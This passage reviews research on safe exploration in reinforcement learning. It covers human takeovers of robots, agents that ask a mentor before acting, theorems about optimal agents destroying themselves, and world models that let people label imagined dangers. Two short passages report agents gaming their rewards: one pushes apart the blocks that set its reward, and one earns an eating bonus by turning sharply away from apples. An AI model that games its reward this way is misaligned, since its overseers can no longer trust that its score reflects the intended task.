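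*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system whose task reward comes from a classifier that recognises success in camera images. The system starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person then watches the robot and, if it is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from, takes over with a 3D mouse.

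| | Tasks | Success after training | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Dong and colleagues | A robot arm fits a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, or unfolds a cloth | 100% for the peg, 95% for the cloth | 20 minutes for the peg |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | One or two arms carry out 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card or fitting a timing belt | 100% in every task, with 100 trials each | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 hours for the belt |
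| Peng and colleagues | A delivery robot drives along a corridor with obstacles and people, and two robots follow a person | 85% to 100% in the corridor, 80% to 100% when following | Under 15 minutes, with about 7 minutes of supervision |

The takeovers were essential for some of these tasks. When Luo, Xu and colleagues gave their robot 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. Demonstrations alone were enough for it to learn to flip an object in a pan every time. In the tasks whose training they plotted, people took over often at first and not at all by the end. Like HIRL, takeovers work only when a person can react in time. The researchers used only demonstrations for the task of knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because correcting the robot in real time was impractical.

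The person can also help too much. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against long takeovers in which the person successfully completes the task, especially early in training, because the robot then overestimates how good its own earlier actions were and training can become unstable.

These studies mainly report success rates and how much people intervened, so they show that takeovers help robots learn quickly but not how many harmful actions people failed to stop. Unlike HIRL, they also don't train a blocker to replace the person. The robot's knowledge of danger is then part of its policy, and the Pong experiment suggests that it could lose this knowledge if training continued after the person stopped watching.

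People are also inconsistent supervisors, and may take over in one situation but let the robot carry on in an almost identical one. *GAINS* (2026) deals with this by predicting the range of results an action might have and choosing actions by how well they do in the worse cases. The robot therefore prefers an action that reliably does fairly well to one that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly. On two real robots, this led to faster training and less unsafe exploration than earlier methods based on takeovers. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats takeovers as expressions of preference that guide the robot's learning, rather than as demonstrations for it to copy.

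### Can a machine decide when to step in?

Supervising a robot constantly is tiring and expensive, and people react with a delay. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this the "human bottleneck", because the person who keeps the robot safe also limits how long it can train. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the takeovers.

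Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most human takeovers have little to do with danger, and that most of the effort of supervision goes to robots that are safe but making no progress. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task and adds up how far its recent progress has fallen short of the expected rate. If the robot stays stuck for long enough, a second program steers it towards a situation from which earlier attempts went well. In five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, the system's average success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps instead of 34.3%.

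A system like this will not detect dangerous behavior that still makes good progress, such as a robot swinging past someone's face to reach its target quickly. Deng and colleagues say that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and lets the system learn when to hand control back. The system chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm towards a recorded demonstration, and a hand-written plan for the task. From time to time it makes the robot work without help to check how good its policy has become. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%.

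The average success rate over five tasks was 89.67%, after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task. People controlled the robot for only 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL on the same tasks. But automatic controllers were in charge for about 55% of the steps, and they depend on someone having programmed a workable plan. With neither the hand-written plan nor people to step in, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks Lin and colleagues used for this test.

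People could override the robot at any time, and did so mainly early in training, when its policy was still poor and could lead it into unsafe states. The 0.77% figure counts only the steps that a person controlled, not the time spent watching, and a person may have to watch throughout to catch the few dangerous moments.

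## Can the agent ask before it acts?

If the agent paused and asked what to do whenever it was unsure, a person would not have to watch it all the time. But the agent would then have to recognise when it needs help, which the person does under continuous blocking.

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) built an agent of this kind and modelled its training on how people raise children. Parents stop a toddler who is about to do something dangerous, comment on an older child's behaviour afterwards, and step back as the child grows up. The algorithm has a counterpart to each of these behaviours, and the person who trains the agent is its "parent".

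Before each step, the agent counts how often it has asked for help in its current surroundings, which in a grid world are the four neighbouring cells. If the count is f, it asks again with probability pᶠ, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In new surroundings f is 0, so the agent always asks. With p = 0.5, it asks half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten.

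To ask, the agent draws two different actions from its policy and waits for the parent to pick one. The parent can also answer "either", or "neither" if both are too dangerous, in which case the agent proposes another pair. In familiar surroundings, the agent acts without asking but records clips of its behaviour. The parent later compares pairs of clips that start in the same state but with different first actions.

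### Training the policy on the answers

Frye and Feige do without a reward model, because an agent searching for the highest predicted reward would keep trying dangerous actions. Instead, they treat the policy's own probabilities as a prediction of what the parent will choose:

P(parent prefers a to b in state s) = π(a|s) / [π(a|s) + π(b|s)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's probabilities in place of the exponentiated scores. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to stepping towards water and 0.2 to stepping away. It then predicts a 25% chance (0.2 / 0.8) that the parent will prefer stepping away. If the parent prefers stepping away, the loss is 1.39, and training shifts probability towards that safer step.

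Frye and Feige tested the algorithm in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. They trained each type of agent 1,000 times and counted the deaths before it learned the best route:

| Method | Average deaths | Questions before acting | Questions about clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons of clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
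| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The cautious Parenting agent and the agent that learned only from clips needed about the same number of answers, but the Parenting agent died an average of 0.6 times per run and the clip-only agent died 47 times. The timing of the questions mattered far more than their number. The Parenting agent still would not satisfy the strict definition of safe exploration, and the parent in these tests was a program that knew the true rewards and never made a mistake.

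### Can the agent outgrow its parent?

An agent that learns only from judgements of single actions may never become more far-sighted than the person judging them. Frye and Feige therefore lengthen the clips as the agent "matures". The parent first compares single actions. Once the policy has settled, the parent compares sequences of two actions, then three, and so on. In each sequence, the policy in training chooses the first action, and the policies from earlier stages choose the rest.

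In chess, for example, a parent who can see only one move ahead might reject a clip that ends two moves before checkmate, because the position looks ordinary. If an earlier policy chooses the last move, the clip ends in a position whose value the parent can see. The parent has to recognise a good result but doesn't need to know how to reach it. With perfect feedback, this procedure is equivalent to value iteration, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by planning one step further ahead at a time.

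In a simulated garden, the parent's own strategy watered about two dry plants per ten-step episode. After 1,000 comparisons at each of four clip lengths, the agent did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five. But the garden was very small, and a person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need three to six hours to make those 4,000 comparisons. Some of this effort may carry over between tasks. In another test, agents that had already trained with a parent in other grid layouts needed fewer questions in new ones.

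### Adding a reason to the answer

Parenting doesn't record whether a rejected action was slow or fatal. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, add this information in an algorithm named JPAL-HA, which builds on Parenting. The person picks an action and also gives a justification, which is either a warning that at least one of the two actions leads to a death or a statement that both are safe. The two answers together set a label μ:

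| The person's answer | Label μ |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first action because the second is unsafe | 1 |
| Prefers the first action for another reason | 0.75 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 |
| Prefers the second action for another reason | 0.25 |
| Prefers the second action because the first is unsafe | 0 |

The loss is lowest when the policy's prediction equals the label. With a label of 0.75, training settles where the preferred action is three times as probable as the slower one, so the agent may still take the slower one. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the rejected action becomes less probable, so training pushes the probability of an unsafe action towards zero. Parenting gives every clear preference a label of 1 or 0, so it discourages slow actions as strongly as fatal ones.

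After a warning, the agent also asks about other actions it could have taken from the same place, such as whether a third direction would have been safe. These are the "hypothetical actions" in the algorithm's name. Asking about them lets the agent map a dangerous area without entering it. A later method asks for justifications of whole imagined clips.

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 simulated training runs on a small island, with p = 0.95. There were 0.07 deaths per run with Parenting, 0.04 with justifications alone, and 0.02 with justifications and hypothetical actions. Justifications alone raised the number of questions before acting from about 26 to 31 per run, and hypothetical actions brought it back to about 26. Lowering p to 0.8 raised deaths to 0.13 per run but removed only about two of these questions, so the more cautious setting added little work for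 the person, at least in this task.

Eight people then trained a small wheeled robot on the same layout, which took them five minutes on average. Kazantzidis and colleagues estimate that a practised person needs 5.9 seconds per question, based on the fastest participant's time on a computer. The average works out at 8.3 seconds per question on the computer and about 11 with the real robot, including its movements. The researchers report how long the participants took but not how many times the agent died, so the evidence that justifications improve safety comes from simulated answers.

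### Why trying everything ends badly

Even a very clever agent can't always explore safely without asking anyone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, so no algorithm does well in both worlds.

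Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, any asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient, since even an agent stuck in a trap meets it by getting as much reward as it can there. By "incapacitated" they mean that the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to get itself destroyed, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a huge loss of ability.

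The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has driven fast along a cliff edge ten times and never does so again. Its experience would be the same in a world where an eleventh drive brings the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to make the eleventh drive. The same argument applies to the twelfth, so the agent keeps repeating every plan for as long as it gets the opportunity.

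If each drive has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% over 100 drives and 0.004% over 1,000. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it.

The theorem assumes that the environment never resets and that no course of action in the real environment keeps reward close to the maximum forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It describes the long run and doesn't predict when the disaster will happen. It also doesn't cover agents that fall short of optimality in some environments. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. This avoids some dangers, but AIXI may never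 discover a better course of action.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can learn about actions it hasn't tried from a mentor, who can be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to its mentor. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over falls to zero, and the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

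In a test on a grid with permanent traps, Mentee had a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, the guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still destroy itself by generalising badly from what it has seen.

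*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with this by making the agent plan for the worst. The agent takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its value in the worst of these models and picks the plan with the highest score. It hands over to the mentor if every plan scores zero, or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do clearly better.

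The safety proof uses an imagined world much like the one in the trap theorem, but with the opposite ending. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't rule this model out beforehand. If β is high enough to include it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least:

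1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability that the agent assigned to this model at the start. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, while with β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid harmless new events unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent still comes to perform at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. But they don't show how quickly either happens, and the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

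### How quickly can the questions stop?

Kosoy gives a rate for a world with a finite number of states and actions and a finite list of hypotheses about how the world and the advisor behave. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. The result assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state.

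Under these conditions, the agent's performance approaches the best possible, even if the advisor's is much worse. If the agent plans over about h steps, the number of times it asks grows in proportion to h^(1/4) and its total loss of reward to h^(3/4). If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, it asks only ten times as many questions, and its average loss per step falls to a tenth. The bound on the number of questions also grows with the number of hypotheses.

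A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge which situations are alike. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base their guarantee on an assumption they name local generalisation. It says that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do there:

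|chance of safety with the mentor's action for s − chance of safety in s with the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

The constant L limits how fast the danger of an action can change between situations. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, using the action from one in the other adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

The agent learns to predict the mentor's action, and follows its prediction only if the mentor chose the same action in a situation close to the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm each can do. With the numbers above, 50 mistakes would add at most five percentage points to the total risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the task gets longer and the agent uses a stricter distance threshold,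 both this added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

An agent can safely ask less and less often only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues consider a case where every possible situation lies on a line cut into many short stretches, and a coin toss sets the safe action in each. An agent that asks about only a few stretches has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would never cause one. The researchers show that, without limits on how complicated the mentor's policy can be, any agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case.

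*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends their first result, which concerned only avoiding catastrophe, to agents that must also earn reward in worlds where mistakes are permanent and nothing resets. An agent whose actions have nearly the same consequences as the mentor's will reach nearly the same situations and earn nearly the same reward. Its average reward per step therefore approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, though it isn't guaranteed to do better.

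The number of questions an agent asks in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, after a million steps the agent would have asked on about 3% of steps if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps for that share to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

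### What has to go right

The agent has to notice when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Parenting does this by counting questions. This suits a small grid, but it treats two places as the same if their neighbouring cells match, even if the cells further away differ. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly, and compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The measure also has to reflect danger. They give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not be similar, even though they are almost the same size. A car that relies on its camera could have the same problem with a dry road and one covered in black ice, because the two can look alike.

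The person also has to know what is dangerous. Frye and Feige restrict their method to settings where people understand the hazards. If a parent approves a harmful action by mistake, the agent carries it out, trains its policy to prefer it, and becomes less likely to ask in that place again. Cohen and Hutter's mentor acts instead of judging proposals. A mentor may fail to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster and still never carry it out, because it is so unusual. A person who only blocks actions would not stop a sequence they failed to recognise as dangerous. But a mentor who sometimes causes accidents can pass on that risk, because the guarantees allow the agent to be about as dangerous as its mentor.

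Finally, the agent needs time to get an answer. A grid world stands still while the agent waits, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 80 metres in 5.9 seconds. The car would have to pause safely or ask well before it reached the danger. Frye and Feige recommend asking about large decisions that people can understand, such as which route to take, rather than individual motor movements. They suggest showing the person a video forecast of each option, but the agent would then have to predict the results of actions it has never taken.

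## Can the agent learn what is dangerous without going there?

A world model can make such predictions. It is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict the agent's next observation, given its recent observations and a proposed action. Feeding each prediction back into the model to make the next one produces an imagined trajectory, such as a car driving off a cliff. A person can judge that trajectory before the agent has done anything dangerous.

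Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into an algorithm named ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). It has three steps:

1. The agent makes recordings in its environment, with no rewards and no person involved. In the experiments it mostly moved at random. The world model learns from these recordings.
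2. The algorithm generates imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step in them good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels and helps to generate the next batch. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model predicts.
3. The agent acts by planning. It searches the world model for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out the start of it, and then plans again. This is known as model predictive control.

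The reward model is an ensemble of four separately trained classifiers. Their average gives the probability that a person would label a step good, neutral or unsafe, and the designer decides how many points each label is worth. In a navigation task, a good step earned 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 30% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.7. In a car-racing game, where a good step earned 10 points, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −1, the same step would score 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.9, and the agent would take it.

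### Which imagined trajectories are worth labelling?

Labels take time, so the algorithm looks for trajectories that will teach the reward model something. It has four aims and generates a separate trajectory for each. In the car-racing game they produced recognisably different behaviour:

| Aim | Why it helps | What the imagined car did |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | The classifiers disagree, so a label is likely to change their predictions | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
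| High predicted reward | Reveals bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | Drove along the road and took a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Adds examples of danger, which are otherwise rare | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Covers behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Stood still, because the earlier data mostly showed moving cars |

This method sends only an imagined agent to unfamiliar places, whereas an exploration bonus for uncertainty, like the one Liang and colleagues used, sends a real agent there.

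The most informative trajectory may also be impossible, such as a car that jumps across the map. The algorithm therefore adds a term for realism:

score = usefulness for the aim + λ × log(probability of the trajectory in the world model)

Suppose a realistic trajectory has a usefulness of 2 and a probability of 0.01, and a strange one has a usefulness of 5 and a probability of one in a million. With λ = 0.1, the two score about 1.5 and 3.6, so the person sees the strange one. With λ = 1, they score about −2.6 and −8.8, so the person sees the realistic one. Strict realism worked best in the car-racing game, where people would struggle to interpret images of impossible driving.

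### A trap the agent never visited

In the navigation task, the agent learned to reach a goal from one corner of a square and was then tested from the opposite corner, with a trap in its way. The comparison agents had learned from labels on their own real behaviour, which had hardly ever taken them near the trap. They identified none of the unsafe states, were caught in the trap in 75% of attempts, and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model identified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

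The high-reward trajectories also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations had led up and to the right towards the goal, and the model predicted that continuing past the goal in that direction would earn even more reward. The algorithm generated trajectories that ended in the far corner, and "neutral" labels corrected the prediction before the agent could act on it.

However, Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that the comparison agents would have no information about the trap. They also wrote the rules of motion by hand instead of learning them, and set λ to zero. Each question concerned a single jump from the start to any point on the square, although the real agent could cover at most 1% of the square's width in one step. The result therefore shows the value of asking about places the agent hasn't been, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned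 simulator can predict what happens there. When the test started from the same corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison agents.

The car-racing game was a fairer test of the whole method, because the world model learned from images and the starting conditions stayed the same. ReQueST again beat both comparison methods, which rarely left the road and so collected few labels for danger. Low predicted reward mattered most of the four aims here. In all the experiments, the "user" was a program with access to the true rewards.

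### Apples near a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the method with real people and a more realistic environment. The agent saw a 3D arena through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

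This time twenty contractors made the recordings. Each spent eight hours moving around the arena, with instructions to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling off. Their 160 hours of work produced 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds. Feedback on imagined clips took only another ten hours. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The contractors drew 500 curves for random clips and then 200 for clips with especially high or low predicted reward.

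A standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true rewards learned to eat all three apples, but it fell off more than 900 times first, even in the best case. It lost one point per fall, and with penalties of five or ten points it failed to learn the task. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, which Rahtz and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude reduction. All the ReQueST falls they counted were contractors' mistakes. The trained ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random.

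In a second version, the danger was a pair of red blocks. The distance between them set the standard agent's reward, so touching them could corrupt its training. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, received a high reward for the rest of the episode, and collected almost no apples. ReQueST's agent took its reward from the contractors' curves, which marked the blocks as dangerous. It was the only agent that could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

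The curves worked much better than simple labels. With only the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed it eating anything. But the curves rewarded being near an apple, so the researchers had to add a hand-written bonus for eating one. The bonus applied when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

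The simulator was also too inaccurate to show whether the finished agent was safe. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions could turn into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the environment that stood in for the real world. They admit this would not be possible in a real project, where any falls during those tests would be real accidents. Planning was also slow. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes with 50 machines working in parallel.

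### Does a world model reduce real-world trial and error?

Comparing two clips is often easier than labelling every step. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines a world model with pairwise preferences. In each round of planning, the agent imagines many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and generates similar ones for the next round. Early rounds contain varied and often poor behaviour, while later ones contain what the reward model currently rates highest. The algorithm saves trajectories from every round and asks for comparisons between the pairs that should be most informative, so it needs no extra simulation to create the questions.

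In a simple maze, this agent reached a 100% success rate after 30 attempts with feedback, compared with 200 for PEBBLE, a leading preference method that uses no world model. Both used 60 comparisons. With two demonstrations to start from, this agent needed 18 attempts. When the agents had to learn from images of the maze, PEBBLE never succeeded, while this agent reached 69% with ten demonstrations.

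These figures leave out the trajectories recorded for the world model. In the simple maze, it needed 1,000 trajectories from the real environment, while PEBBLE's preparation took 150. This brings the totals to 1,030 with the world model and 350 with PEBBLE, so for the first user, the world model requires more trial and error in the real environment. But the model can be reused. If each further user needs only 30 trajectories with it and 350 without it, the world model needs fewer in total from the fourth user onwards (1,120 compared with 1,400).

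The recordings came from random movements in the simple maze and from a search for novelty in the harder tasks. Both are among the riskiest ways to explore. Liu and colleagues measured success but not harm, had an error-free program answer the questions, and left safety-critical tasks to future work. Their results support using world models to save effort, but they don't show that the whole process is safer.

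### Five minutes of driving in a simulator

In ReQueST, the person has to wait while the computer generates queries. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* describes DROPJ, a method in which the person produces the clips by driving a car inside the world model with the arrow keys, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. The program cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and gives a preference only if both are. If one is unsafe, the program automatically records the other as preferred. A reward model learns from the answers, using the same label scale as Kazantzidis and colleagues' earlier algorithm, and the agent then plans as in ReQueST.

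The researchers tested both methods with a real user in the car-racing game, where driving on grass counts as unsafe. These are the times for the best agent from each method:

| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the clips | About 242 minutes of waiting | 5 minutes of driving |
| Giving feedback | 3,675 labels in about 102 minutes | 500 comparisons in about 66 minutes |

The waiting time depends on the computer, which took over three minutes for each 50-step clip. A faster machine would shorten the wait, but more complicated tasks would lengthen it. Both methods also needed the same world model, which was trained on 600 recorded drives. If each drive took about 30 seconds, like the drives inside the simulator, recording them took another five hours of human time.

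To isolate the effect of the driving, the researchers combined it with ReQueST's labels. The clips were more varied and the agent scored higher, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The time spent on grass did not change. Replacing the labels with comparisons raised the score further for the same amount of feedback, but again had no clear effect on time spent on grass.

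Only the safety reasons made the agent more careful. After 300 comparisons, the agent trained with them spent significantly less time on grass than agents trained on preferences alone, and it slowed down for turns that the others took too fast. It also scored lower than the best preference-only agent. The researchers suggest using preferences alone for a real race and safety reasons for a city centre.

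An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in the real game scored higher, about 2,800, but took roughly 50,000 steps on grass while learning. Its reward added 10 points for each new patch of road and subtracted only one for leaving the road, so the penalty did little to discourage driving on grass. When a second person answered DROPJ's questions, the resulting agent scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass in ten test drives, though ten drives are too few to rule out that it occasionally would.

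In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, giving a hazard a slightly higher weight made the agent more careful about it. An agent with more weight on grass than on potholes almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and reversing the weights had the opposite effect. When the researchers lowered the weight for hitting cars, the agent also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

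### Wrong answers and unfamiliar roads

To simulate human mistakes, the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. DROPJ's score fell a little and its time on grass remained close to the minimum, while agents trained on plain preferences got much worse. On DROPJ's label scale, a wrong answer about two harmless clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75.

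Errors about danger did far more damage. DROPJ was somewhat robust when up to 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but it broke down once the share passed 15%. Real disagreement was much rarer. Both people answered 293 pairs with an unsafe clip and disagreed on six, or 2%. They disagreed on 23% of the harmless pairs, mostly in debatable cases.

But the two people giving feedback could skip questions, and both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulator had produced nonsense. Skipping keeps bad labels out of the training data, but the reward model then learns nothing from those situations. If the simulator is worst at predicting rare accidents, the skipped situations may be the ones where feedback is needed most.

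The researchers also changed the game after training. The agent could still drive the track in the opposite direction, and a wider road made little difference. On a narrower road, the agent trained on plain preferences could not stay on the track unless they retuned its planning, while DROPJ's agent tried to stay on it even if it had to stop. Changing the colour of either the grass or the road had little effect, but changing both made the agent drive much worse. It had probably learned that grey is safe and green is not, which would be dangerous on a road covered in leaves.

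DROPJ's agent could learn from a crude world model. A model trained on 25 recorded drives instead of 600 could barely reproduce a turn, yet the agent lost little in score or safety. With ten drives, the agent could hardly drive. The version with potholes and cars generally needed more recordings.

### Who takes the risk when making the recordings?

All of these methods move the agent's mistakes into a simulator, but the simulator has to learn from real events. DROPJ reports no unsafe states during training, but that count excludes the recordings used to train the simulator. The researchers made these recordings by driving mostly safely and sometimes leaving the road on purpose, to stand in for past accidents. This was harmless because they were only driving on grass in a video game, but deliberately crashing a real car would be dangerous.

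Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their random exploration may enter unsafe states, but argue that the same world model can serve many tasks, which spreads the accidents across them. If the recordings include 100 accidents and the model serves 50 tasks, that is two accidents per task. This argument is reasonable for minor accidents, such as a dented bumper, but not for one that destroys the robot or kills someone. They also suggest replacing random exploration with safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

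Rahtz and colleagues tested whether safe recordings are enough to train a safe agent. They removed every trajectory in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained new world models on the rest, and collected new feedback. The resulting agents were about as safe as those trained with the full set of recordings. The agents didn't need examples of falls because people had marked the area near the edge as dangerous. Researchers could also record people doing work they do anyway, which would cause no additional accidents.

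Whether the agent can learn what is dangerous without going there depends on whether the danger has a visible border. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a small change from a safe grip can break the cup. The robot could practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the model applies what it learns to porcelain. DROPJ also suggests this, and proposes letting vehicles bump gently into foam barriers. For a cliff, it proposes treating the area near the edge as unsafe, as Rahtz and colleagues did.

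Driving is a difficult case because competent drivers rarely show what happens after a serious mistake. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore stage mistakes in a driving simulator. Half-trained agents and scripted errors cause collisions, and an expert records what the driver should have done at each moment. The world model learns both what a mistake leads to and how to avoid it. However, the expert is a reinforcement learning agent trained over millions of simulated steps, and the approach requires a good driving simulator, whereas ReQueST and DROPJ were designed for tasks without a good simulator.

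Some evidence suggests that a world model can predict failures it has not been shown. *Prophet*, a robot world model described in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object, after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. However, it may have learned to predict failures from the data it was trained on before fine-tuning. Stopping short is also a small departure from success, and a model that predicts it well may still be wrong about a collision.

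### What if the simulator is wrong?

A world model can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead the agent into danger, because an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick plans the model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares 128 plans. The model correctly predicts a reward of 5 for 127 of them. The last plan crosses a hole that never appeared in the recordings, and the model predicts a reward of 6 instead of −100. The agent chooses that plan, even though the model is right about 99% of the plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes for reasons like this that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

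The model's errors can make danger look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car has to stay out of two areas, but the recordings never show it entering one of them. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that area, the next image shows the car somewhere safe, as if it had teleported. A person judging that clip might well call it safe.

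Seo and colleagues address this by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict what happens next, and if their predictions differ more than they normally do on familiar data, a safety filter counts the outcome as a failure. The filter replaces any action that it predicts will eventually lead to failure. It prevented failures in simulation and on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the recordings leave out most of the ways the tower can fall. But the robot also avoids unfamiliar actions that are harmless.

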